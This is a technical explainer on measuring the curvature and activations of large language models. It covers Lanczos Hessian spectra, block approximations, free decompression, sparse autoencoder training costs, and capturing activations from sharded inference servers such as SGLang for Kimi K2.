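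The first round is already enough to estimate the participation ratio. The number $\alpha_1$ estimates the average eigenvalue, and $\alpha_1^2 + \beta_1^2$ estimates the average squared eigenvalue, so the ratio is about

$$\frac{P\,\alpha_1^2}{\alpha_1^2 + \beta_1^2}.$$

In the example, the ratio is $4 \times 2.25 / 4.5 = 2$, which is correct. If a few eigenvalues dominate, one probe gives a noisy estimate, so it is better to average over several. The ratio is meaningful only for matrices without negative eigenvalues, such as covariances, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the average.

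Earlier researchers applied the method mainly to image classifiers, where they typically found many small eigenvalues and about as many large outliers as there were classes. Language-model researchers now use it routinely. For example, *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training models with low-precision weights, uses several probes and 200,000 tokens of training text to estimate Hessian spectra.

### False duplicates and the memory needed to prevent them

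In exact arithmetic, every new vector $q_{j+1}$ is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, even though step 3 subtracts only two components, so the analyst would need to keep only the last two or three vectors. In practice, rounding error destroys this orthogonality. Once a Ritz value has converged to a large eigenvalue, later vectors start to regain a component along the corresponding eigenvector, and the algorithm finds the same eigenvalue again. The output then contains two or more nearly identical Ritz values where the Hessian has one eigenvalue. These duplicates are called ghosts.

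Ghosts do limited harm to the overall density, because the copies roughly split the original eigenvalue's weight. But they mislead anyone counting outliers, and they waste matrix-vector products on eigenvalues the algorithm has already found. Granziol compared runs with and without a correction on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found several ghosts after 25 rounds. He therefore advises staying below 20 rounds and often uses 10.

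The correction, called re-orthogonalisation, is to store every earlier vector and remove from each new vector any component along the earlier ones. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) used it to run 1,200 rounds on a model with 150 million parameters outside its embedding layers. Without it, they lost accuracy after about 100 rounds, regardless of numerical precision. The stored vectors took up about 750 GB across 16 H100 GPUs.

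According to a rule of thumb from the same study, $m$ rounds of the method resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest. The table applies this rule to a 120-billion-parameter model, with the vectors stored as 16-bit numbers.

| Rounds | Smallest eigenvalue resolved, as a share of the largest | Storage for all vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/100 | 2.4 TB |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | 24 TB |
| 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 | 288 TB |

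Even ten vectors would fill thirty 80 GB GPUs, not counting the model. The 16-bit format may also be too imprecise for long runs. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in bfloat16 barely changed the spectrum of the small Pythia model, but Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with a 16-bit format over their much longer runs and used 32 bits.

Deep runs reveal structure in the spectrum that shallow runs cannot. Meterez and colleagues trained their model, which had a vocabulary of 8,192, on 3 billion tokens. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a head of roughly 8,000 large eigenvalues, about one per vocabulary entry, mostly in the layer that converts the final vector into predictions. Below it was a long tail that followed a power law, with directions spread over all the layers in proportion to their size. The tail had the same shape at every batch size. The researchers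 checked the method on artificial spectra with known answers, and found that one probe was enough and that 100 million tokens gave the same result as 10 million. The remaining weakness is that the study doesn't show whether a model a thousand times larger has the same head and tail.

A similar run on Kimi K2 would require a feasible amount of computation. With 10 million tokens per product, 1,200 products would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.2% of the model's training compute. However, storing the vectors as 32-bit numbers would take 5 petabytes.

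### Ten numbers for 70 and 120 billion parameters

Granziol applied HessFormer to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. He used ten rounds, one probe and no re-orthogonalisation, and budgeted three hours on eight H200 GPUs for each Hessian-vector product. On a quarter of the Wikitext-2 dataset, the ten Ritz values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000. The one at 0.0145 had nearly all the weight. The combined weight of the other nine corresponds to about 50 eigenvalues out of 70 billion.

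So the result gives information about a few dozen extreme directions and almost none about the rest of the spectrum. On news text, the heavy spike was at 0.000001 instead of 0.0145, and Granziol leaves open whether most of the eigenvalues are exactly zero or merely small. An entropy effective rank computed from such an estimate would be meaningless, because it depends on how the eigenvalues inside that spike differ from one another.

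Some of the extreme values are doubtful too. A real eigenvalue of this 70-billion-parameter model should have a weight of around 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one divided by the number of parameters. In a smaller model, Granziol dismissed an outlier as a ghost because its weight was far below the share of one eigenvalue. Two of the ten values on news text have weights of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, so by the same test they are probably artefacts. The two most negative values also lie within about 1% of each other on both datasets, as they would if one were a ghost of the other. Even ten rounds may be enough to produce ghosts.

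Granziol and Juarev went further and estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which they believe is the first for a language model at that scale. They call their approach "faithful spectral analysis of the true Hessian". The run used ten rounds, sequences of 64 tokens from Wikitext-2 and a step size of $10^{-4}$. They kept only the most recent vectors and did not re-orthogonalise.

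Ten rounds determine at most 19 moments of the spectrum and resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. The resolution is probably worse for a Hessian with large eigenvalues of both signs. Meterez and colleagues point out that the algorithm must then resolve both ends of the spectrum, which effectively halves the number of rounds. Five effective rounds resolve eigenvalues down to only about a twenty-fifth of the largest.

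The short sequences may also change the curvature of the loss, because a model predicts worse from at most 63 preceding tokens than from a long context. The 120-billion-parameter result therefore describes the extreme curvature of a specific and unusual loss.

The matrix-vector products may also be inaccurate. A typical entry of a unit vector with 120 billion coordinates is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which shifts a weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after multiplication by the step size. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would cancel the shift for nearly all weights of that size, and the loss would be far worse in bfloat16. The paper's error analysis covers rounding in the gradients but not in the shifted weights. In the tests on the small Pythia model, the outliers disappeared at a step of $10^{-5}$, where the typical shift was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, larger than in the 120-billion-parameter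 run. Later Lanczos vectors may concentrate on fewer weights and so lose less to rounding, and the researchers report no obvious precision artefacts. Repeating the run with a larger step would be a good check.

The spectrum has large negative eigenvalues, directions where the loss curves downward. Granziol and Juarev take them as a sign that the model has not memorised the text and suggest a link to hallucination, but they call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not published the training data. Other explanations seem at least as likely. GPT-OSS-120B was trained further as a reasoning model, so its final training did not optimise its loss on raw encyclopedia text. Meterez and colleagues also found large negative eigenvalues in their small model when they rescaled the Hessian the way the Adam optimizer rescales gradients. Those directions lay almost entirely in the matrices that widen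 the vector in the feed-forward layers, and the researchers suspect that the cause is neurons that almost never activate.

The papers therefore claim more than their evidence from models with 70 and 120 billion parameters supports. That evidence shows only that Hessian-vector products are feasible at this scale and that ten of them roughly estimate the largest eigenvalues.

### Curvature in blocks

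A rival approach builds an approximation of the curvature that is small enough to store. It assumes that weights in different layers do not interact, so the matrix consists of one block per layer with zeros elsewhere. The main application is influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its training data included an extra copy of some example. For an example $z$, the calculation requires

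$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Lanczos-type methods can solve this equation, but only with a new series of products for each gradient. With a stored approximation, the analyst inverts the matrix once and reuses it.

The blocks are still too big to store, even for a single Kimi K2 expert matrix. K-FAC replaces each block with a Kronecker product of two small matrices, where every entry of one multiplies a full copy of the other. The first is the covariance of the layer's inputs, and the second is the covariance of the gradients at its output. For the expert matrix, these are 7,168 × 7,168 and 2,048 × 2,048, and they take up 0.2 GB together. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this product but re-estimates the eigenvalues from actual gradients, which improves the fit. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used it in 2023 to compute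 influence functions for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption that layers do not interact. For a random probe $v$, the part of the product that belongs to layer $b$ is

$$(Hv)_b = H_{bb}v_b + \sum_{c \neq b} H_{bc}v_c.$$

A block-diagonal matrix keeps only the first term. This term was computed by setting all entries of the probe outside layer $b$ to zero, then compared with the full product. If the layers did not interact, the relative error would be 0 and the cosine between the two vectors would be 1.

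| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B, WikiText | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B coder, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically. The Qwen result does show that layers interact, but the size of the error depends partly on the number of layers. The sum contains 27 cross-blocks, and with a random probe their contributions point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add. An error of 0.94 means that cross-blocks account for about 88% of the squared length (0.94²) and the layer's own block for about 12%, which implies a cosine of about 0.34, close to the measured 0.31. Each cross-block contributes about 3.3% on average, so a typical one is roughly half as large as the layer's own block in Frobenius norm, and the error is large because there are many of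 them.

This is a serious problem for estimating a spectrum. A block-diagonal approximation keeps the full Hessian's diagonal entries, so it gives the correct average eigenvalue. But the average squared eigenvalue depends on all the entries, and based on the Qwen figures, the approximation would keep only about 12% of it. The eigenvalues would then appear about a third as spread out as they really are.

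The coder result is harder to believe. An error of 1.21 with a cosine near 0 implies that the layer's own term is about 70% as long as the full product. Since the full product includes that term, the cosine should be about 0.7, unless the cross-blocks cancel the term in almost every layer. Noise in the two products would explain the numbers better, because unrelated noise gives a cosine near 0 and an error above 1. The average absolute difference between the two products was also about 20 times smaller than for Qwen, so rounding error could more easily exceed it. Computing the same product twice with different step sizes would show how much of the result is noise.

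Neither test measures the quality of influence estimates. Those estimates apply an inverse to gradients, which are far from random directions, and $\lambda$ suppresses the directions with little curvature. Users mostly care about which training examples rank highest, and a ranking can be right even when the underlying numbers have large errors. EK-FAC also normally approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the part of the Hessian that remains if the model's outputs depend linearly on its weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its cross-blocks could be larger or smaller than those of the full Hessian. A direct test would compare EK-FAC's rankings with rankings from a solver that uses full products, or with models retrained without the supposedly influential examples.

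### Extrapolating from a small submatrix

Some matrices are so large or so scattered that even matrix-vector products can't be computed. *Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression* (Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) calls these matrices impalpable and estimates their spectra from a small sample. The analyst picks row numbers at random, keeps only the entries where those rows meet the matching columns, and decomposes the resulting submatrix exactly.

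The submatrix's spectrum differs from the full matrix's. In the paper's main example, the full matrix is 32,000 × 32,000, and each entry is the average product of corresponding numbers in two rows of 50,000 random numbers. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, a 1,000 × 1,000 submatrix has eigenvalues between about 0.74 and 1.30, and the full matrix has eigenvalues between about 0.04 and 3.24. The average is 1 in both cases, but the spread grows with the size of the matrix.

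Free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with very large random matrices, gives a rule for this growth. The method first encodes the submatrix's $n_s$ eigenvalues in a function called the Stieltjes transform:

$$m(z) = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} \frac{1}{\lambda_i - z}.$$

A further change of variables turns $m$ into the R-transform, $R(z)$. If a matrix of size $n$ meets the conditions of the theory, taking a submatrix of size $n_s$ replaces $R(z)$ with $R(z\,n_s/n)$. Free decompression reverses this by replacing the submatrix's $R(z)$ with $R(z\,n/n_s)$, then converts the result into a density. In the example, the submatrix has $R(z) = 1/(1 - z/50)$. Multiplying $z$ by 32 gives $1/(1 - 32z/50)$, which is the correct R-transform for the full matrix.

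That example is favourable, because the exact answer is known and belongs to the same family as the sample. A harder test used a matrix of similarities between the gradients of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for different images and classes. From a 2,048-wide submatrix, the method estimated the spectrum of a 50,000-wide matrix in 26 seconds, compared with almost 19 hours for direct computation. The average eigenvalue was off by 2.4%. However, the researchers first removed more than 5,000 near-zero eigenvalues, which required the full matrix and could not have been done with only a small sample.

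The original paper claimed that choosing rows and columns at random was enough to satisfy the theory. *Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) corrects this claim, since random selection does not guarantee the required kind of randomness for every matrix. It also extends the method to spectra with several separate clusters, and reports tests on Hessian and activation matrices from neural networks and on image diffusion models.

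*Spectral Estimation with Deformed Decompression* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that free decompression does not cover covariance matrices except in the pure-noise case, which the original example used. Its replacement method starts from the Gram matrix of the data, which has one row per data point. Each new coordinate adds one simple term to this matrix, however many coordinates there already are. When the terms are independent, the Gram matrix's R-transform grows in proportion to their number, so the method multiplies $R$ itself by the growth factor instead of multiplying $z$.

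They again went from 1,000 to 32,000, this time with coordinates of two different variances, and recovered the shape of the full spectrum. The method also worked on the Hessian of a logistic regression, a simple classifier, at the same sizes. On 8,000 photographs from the STL-10 dataset, the method took 8 seconds instead of 580. The average eigenvalue was off by 0.03%, but the shape of the spectrum was less accurate.

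None of the main experiments in the original paper or in *Deformed Decompression* uses a matrix from a language model. The Hessian of such a model would be a poor candidate for the method, partly because the theory of deformed decompression does not extend in general to matrices with negative eigenvalues. Scale is also a problem. Estimating the spectrum of Kimi K2's Hessian from a 1,000-wide submatrix would mean extrapolating to a matrix a billion times wider, whereas these experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 32. The bound on the error grows as a power of that factor, so if the power were one half, the bound would grow to about 32,000 times the initial error.

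The covariance of the 786,432 inner coordinates in one Kimi K2 layer looks more suitable, because a sample of 8,000 coordinates would require a growth factor of only 98. But with 3 billion tokens, the spread that the method corrects for is only about 3%. Correlation between coordinates is the larger danger. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue would be about 800 in the sample and 79,000 in the full covariance. The theory describes the proportion of eigenvalues in each range, and a single eigenvalue is a negligible proportion. The method could therefore miss the eigenvalue of the layer's most prominent direction, and it doesn't return directions in any case.

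Lanczos quadrature suits this covariance better. The vectors have only 786,432 entries, so storing 1,200 of them in 32-bit numbers takes less than 4 GB, and full re-orthogonalisation is easy. But each round requires a pass over the tokens, so the analyst must keep the activations or rerun the model 1,200 times.

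## The case for learning a dictionary instead of decomposing

Singular vectors and principal components are orthogonal, and a 7,168-dimensional space has at most 7,168 orthogonal directions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, that the model represents with a direction. A model may have many more than 7,168 features, in which case no orthogonal decomposition can give each one its own direction. On this view, researchers should instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

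### More features than dimensions

The idea that models store more features than they have dimensions is called the superposition hypothesis. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes it as

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j w_j, \qquad n > d,$$

where the $w_j$ are the feature directions and all but a few of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any one token.

Superposition can work because random directions in a wide space are almost perpendicular. At width 7,168, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.012. Suppose a model uses 262,144 random directions and 64 are active at strength 1. Taking the dot product of the activation with one direction gives that feature's strength with an error of about 0.09, which is small enough to tell active features from inactive ones. If all 262,144 were active together, the error would be about 6, which is too large to tell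 them apart. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once. The geometry shows only that a model could store features this way, and the evidence that models do so is indirect.

Principal component analysis (PCA) can mix features together, as an example with three features in two dimensions shows. Suppose features A, B and C point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and appear independently on about 3%, 2% and 1% of tokens. The principal components then lie at about −15 and 75 degrees, and every feature has a nonzero projection onto both.

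| Active feature | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| B | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | −0.26 | −0.97 |

The first component contrasts A with B, and someone reading it might well invent a concept to explain the contrast. A dictionary with three entries uses a single number to describe nearly every token that has any of these features.

The advantage of a learned dictionary over a decomposition comes from sparsity. *Position* (2025), a paper on using autoencoders for discovery, notes that PCA already minimises the reconstruction error if the encoder and decoder are both linear. To do better, an autoencoder needs a nonlinear step that selects different entries for different tokens.

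### The TopK autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use a function called TopK for this step. It keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ is $n \times d$, the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $d \times n$, and the columns of the decoder are the dictionary entries. Older designs used a penalty on the size of the coefficients to make them sparse, which also shrank the coefficients that should have stayed large. A typical training step goes as follows:

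1. Take a batch of activations, for example 4,096 tokens from many texts.
2. Multiply them by the encoder, which gives $n$ scores per token.
3. Keep the $k$ largest scores for each token.
4. Rebuild each activation from the $k$ matching entries and compute the loss.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both matrices.
6. Update the weights with the Adam optimizer and rescale each dictionary entry to length 1.

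The encoder is fast but imprecise. In the two-dimensional example, suppose A and B are both active at strength 1. Their directions partly cancel, so an encoder that uses the feature directions themselves scores each at only 0.5. Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers both at full strength by adding entries one at a time and refitting all the coefficients after each addition. On dictionaries for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Mendoza-Smith found that this method cut the reconstruction error by 15% to 25% but processed 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

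Many entries in large dictionaries also tend to go unused. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of entries stopped activating, or "died", during training. To reduce this, they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both measures, only 7% of the entries in their largest dictionary were dead.

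Training also has no single correct answer, and different random starting weights give different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with several random seeds on ten models, from Pythia's 70 million parameters to Llama's 70 billion. They count an entry as shared if its cosine similarity with an entry from another run is at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, 47% to 63% of all entries were shared, compared with only 5% to 11% of the 50 entries whose removal most damaged the model's predictions.

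They trace the second result to massive activations, which put 70% to 99.9% of the variance of these models' middle layers along the first principal component. An autoencoder can reconstruct that component from one aligned entry, or from several partly aligned entries whose other parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution because it limits only the number of coefficients. A penalty on the coefficients' size favors the single entry, which needs a coefficient of 1, while two entries at 45 degrees on either side need 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

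Subtracting the first principal component before training, and adding it back to the output, raised sharing among the top 50 entries from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so about a third or more of the entries still depend on the seed. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues which found that the subspaces these entries span largely recur even where the entries don't. It may therefore be safer to draw conclusions from groups of entries than from a single one.

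### The price of training

The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token, with two for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for the backward pass. An autoencoder has $2dn$ weights, which gives about $12dn$ operations per token. The exact count for dense matrices is nearer $10dn$, because the language model stays fixed, so the encoder doesn't have to pass gradients back to it.

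Training a dictionary of 262,144 features at width 7,168 takes 2.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, about 220 times the work of updating a covariance matrix. Three billion tokens take 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an H100 GPU runs at half its peak speed, about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, training would take 37 GPU-hours. This is probably optimistic, because the step times reported in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026) work out to less than half that speed, which would make it about 80 GPU-hours.

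The 3.8 billion weights take up 15 GB as 32-bit numbers, and their gradients take up another 15 GB. Adam stores two running averages per weight, which add 30 GB and bring the total to 60 GB. Each batch also produces a table of 4,096 × 262,144 scores, which takes over 4 GB per copy, and training needs several copies. With the same number of features at a width of 2,304, chanind-goodfire measured peak memory use of 53 GB, of which weights, gradients and averages account for only 19 GB. Adding the other 34 GB to the 60 GB gives 94 GB, which is more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold.

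Larger dictionaries also take more tokens to train. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size. Total operations therefore grow roughly as $n^{1.65}$, so doubling the dictionary about triples the computation.

### How far dictionaries have scaled

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. A dictionary with as many features at Kimi K2's width would have about 230 billion weights. Training it on the same number of tokens would take about 5.5 × 10²² operations, or 2% of the compute that trained Kimi K2.

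With the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of its own activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. On the usual measure, the same autoencoder recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. That measure uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline, which harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The researchers therefore prefer the compute comparison, which implies that the part of the activations missing from the reconstruction contributes a great deal to the model's predictions.

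The largest published effort since then appears to be by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, from March 2025. They trained cross-layer transcoders, a relative of the autoencoder, with up to 30 million features across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the feed-forward networks in that layer and every later one. The extra decoder weights require a lot of compute. The team estimates that training 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,800 H100-hours.

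A transcoder predicts what the feed-forward networks do, so researchers can put it in their place and trace how one feature triggers another. But the result is a separate network trained to imitate the original, and it may reach the same output by a different route. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing error back in, which makes the outputs identical, but they acknowledge that the mechanisms could still differ. They tested this by pushing the original model's activations along a feature's direction, and the effects generally matched the traced circuit, with some deviations. Singular vectors come directly from the original model's weights, even if they can't be traced through a whole feed-forward layer.

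Other recent dictionaries are smaller or less well documented. In June 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a 2.1-million-feature autoencoder for the middle layer of GPT-4o. Goodfire trained an autoencoder on its 3 billion Kimi K2 Thinking activations and used the features to steer the model's reasoning as it ran, but the post gives neither the dictionary's size nor its reconstruction error. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes two autoencoders the company had already released for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

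Adding features to a dictionary does not always improve it. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for three sites in every layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. On attention outputs, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less reliably than smaller ones with the same number of active features. The researchers suspect that large dictionaries split stable features into less consistent fragments.

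### Cheaper training

With $k = 64$, reconstructing a token uses only 64 of the 262,144 entries, but ordinary matrix multiplication processes all of them. Sparse kernels are GPU routines that skip the zeros. The encoder still scores every entry, which takes $2dn$ operations, but the remaining work falls to about $10dk$ operations, roughly a thousandth as many. In principle, this cuts training computation to about a sixth, though GPUs handle scattered memory access less efficiently than dense multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method but did not use it. The reduction would be larger for their transcoders, which have many more decoder weights. Memory use hardly changes, because Adam still stores averages for every weight.

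Mendoza-Smith's expander dictionaries, presented in July 2026, reduce the number of weights instead. Each entry can be non-zero in only a few coordinates, which are chosen at random and fixed before training. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a dictionary with 16,384 entries of 7 coordinates each had 293 times fewer decoder weights than the dense version and kept 84% of the dense version's score for recovering the model's predictions. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was just over 60%.

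The 84% is less impressive than it sounds because the score uses the same lenient comparison with zeroed activations. The average relative error was 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the dense dictionary. The study also compared an expander dictionary with 30 coordinates per entry to an ordinary dictionary with the same number of decoder weights, which allows only 240 entries. The ordinary dictionary scored slightly higher on Qwen (0.906 compared with 0.894) and clearly higher on Llama (0.767 compared with 0.707). Mendoza-Smith shows that most of this gap disappears when matching pursuit replaces the encoder, so the gap comes mainly from the expander's encoder. Even so, 240 entries in a 2,048-dimensional space can score 0.906, so the score is a poor test of whether a dictionary has found the model's features.

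An entry limited to 7 of 2,048 coordinates also can't closely match a feature whose direction is spread evenly over all of them, because their cosine is at most 0.06. The entry can still help to rebuild the activation. When two language models rated entries for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, the dense dictionary for the small Pythia model averaged 3.59 and the 7-coordinate version averaged 2.83. The expander dictionary did as well as the dense one when it used 200 of the 512 coordinates, but the saving was then only a factor of 2.6.

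Lower numerical precision looks more useful. In Goodfire's own tests, chanind-goodfire compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. 16-bit weights barely affected quality. Problems appeared when Adam's running averages were stored in fewer than 16 bits, mainly on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the first in a sequence. The table gives the reconstruction error on first tokens for Gemma dictionaries with 32,768 features, and the peak memory for dictionaries with 1,048,576 features.

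| Weights | Adam's averages | Error relative to full precision | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.00 | does not fit on one H100 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 | 54.4 GiB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.5 GiB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 23.5 | 45.5 GiB |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 24.4 | 77.3 GiB |

Ordinary rounding discards any change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring 8-bit values. Stochastic rounding moves a value up or down at random, so a change of a tenth of the gap moves the value by a full gap one time in ten, and the average change is correct. It used no extra memory and made each step only 1.6% slower. The 4-bit version needed more memory than the 8-bit one because of how the software handles its buffers.

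The tests left first tokens out of the training data, so the large errors occurred on inputs the autoencoders had never seen. These errors matter if an analyst later applies the dictionary to whole texts. On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, the 8-bit version was indistinguishable from the full-precision version. For the Kimi K2 example, 16-bit weights and gradients with 8-bit averages would need 23 GB instead of 60 GB, which should make training possible on a single GPU.

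Goodfire also trained a million-feature dictionary for Gemma on one H100, but only for 200 steps, to demonstrate that such a run fits in memory. The same report gives reason to doubt that a million features are useful. Classification scores stayed between 0.775 and 0.792 for dictionaries of 32,768 to 524,288 features, a range too small for the benchmark to resolve. Either the extra features add little or the tasks are too coarse to detect what they add.

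### Dictionaries against PCA

Direct comparisons of autoencoders with PCA on the same activations are rare. Delisle and Tan made one, using autoencoders with dictionaries four times as large as the model's width and 64 active entries per token. One PCA baseline used the same 64 leading components for every token. The other chose 64 components for each token, which is fairer because the autoencoder also chooses its entries for each token. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than both baselines, but failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

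Excluding the first component is essential. For Qwen-2.5-7B, nearly all the variance lies along that component, so the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside it. Training with the first component removed cut that error by about a third for Qwen, and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models tested.

The comparison supports the claim that activations are closer to sparse sums of many directions than to sums of a few perpendicular ones, but the autoencoder has four times as many directions to choose from, and training optimised it for exactly this score. The comparison also doesn't show whether dictionary entries are easier to interpret than principal components. Gao and colleagues came closer to that question by testing whether a single feature could predict properties such as sentiment or language in 61 classification tasks. Their features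 beat individual coordinates of the residual stream, but coordinates are a weak baseline, and principal components would have been harder to beat.

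## Capturing activations from large models, and whether to store them

Dictionary training, covariance estimates and most other analyses of activations start by recording vectors inside a running model. For a small model on one GPU, this takes a few lines of code to attach a hook, a function that saves a chosen layer's output each time the layer finishes. A trillion-parameter model does not fit on one GPU, and the software that runs it at a useful speed rearranges the tokens in ways that break simple hooks. The analyst must also choose between storing tens of terabytes of activations and rerunning the model for each new analysis.

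### Reading from a model split over several GPUs

Engineers often split a large model in two ways at once. Pipeline parallelism, as the Kempner Institute's *Distributed Inference* defines it, puts different layers on different GPUs or machines, and tensor parallelism splits the computation inside a layer. According to the documentation of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, engineers commonly use tensor parallelism among the GPUs in one machine and pipeline parallelism between machines.

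Pipeline parallelism causes little trouble, because the hook only has to run on the machine that holds the chosen layer. Tensor parallelism is harder. Suppose eight GPUs share a feed-forward network. Each GPU holds an eighth of the inner coordinates, $h^{(g)}$, and the matching columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, so it can compute only one term of the layer's update:

$$f(x) = \sum_{g=1}^{8} W_{\text{down}}^{(g)}\, h^{(g)}.$$

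Each term is a vector of the full width $d$. The GPUs then add their terms in an all-reduce, which leaves the complete sum on every GPU. A hook that runs before the all-reduce records only one of the eight terms. That term has the right length and its covariance has the right shape, so the analyst could easily publish its spectrum without noticing the error. A hook that runs on every GPU after the all-reduce records eight identical copies, which would turn the 43 TB of Kimi K2 activations into 344 TB.

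### Why a simple hook fails in a fast server

At 100 tokens per second, processing 3 billion tokens would take almost a year. Goodfire therefore used an inference server, a program designed to keep GPUs busy while it handles many requests. vLLM and SGLang are the leading open-source inference servers. Tensor parallelism interferes with hooks, and so do three of these servers' other optimisations.

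A simple program stacks texts into a rectangular block, with one row of tokens per text. An inference server instead merges requests by joining their tokens end to end in one long table, and it uses a mask to stop tokens from attending to other requests. It also splits long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate passes.

Suppose one pass contains requests of 300, 50 and 700 tokens. The table has 1,050 rows, with boundaries at 0, 300, 350 and 1,050. Counting from zero, row 620 is position 270 of the third request. If that request is the second chunk of a long document, and the first chunk had 4,096 tokens, row 620 is position 4,366 of the document. A simple hook receives the 1,050 rows without any of this information.

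Without a record of which text and position each activation came from, an analyst could still compute one covariance over all the text, but could not separate out the first token of each text, which often has massive activations, or keep separate totals for code and prose. The analyst also could not compute the Gram matrix of a single text or find the passages that activate a feature.

The remaining obstacle is the CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that the server makes once and then replays to avoid the delay of launching each operation separately. A Python hook runs during recording but not during replay. The recording can include a copy operation, but it can't easily include a decision, such as saving activations only for certain requests.

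### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire kept its changes to SGLang small by capturing activations only during prefill, when the model processes all tokens of a given text at once. To get activations from the model's own reasoning, researchers generate the text first and then feed it back as input. Prefill makes good use of a GPU's arithmetic units, whereas generation produces one token at a time for each request and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Goodfire left out CUDA graphs because they mainly help generation.

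The pipeline reads the residual stream just after the GPUs have combined the feed-forward update and added it. Each GPU then has the complete vectors, and there is nothing to reassemble. The activations reach the disk in four steps:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a part of its own memory that the program reserved in advance. The copy is fast because it stays on the GPU, and the model can continue with the next layer.
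2. The program adds a small record to a queue in the computer's main memory. The record contains the location of the copy, information about which tokens it covers, and an event marker that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) waits for the event and moves the activations into pinned memory. This is main memory that the operating system may not move or swap to disk, so the GPU can transfer data to it quickly in the background.
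4. A writer thread cuts the merged table back into individual texts. It labels each piece with its text, token positions and chunk number so that later programs can rejoin long documents, then compresses the data and writes it to disk.

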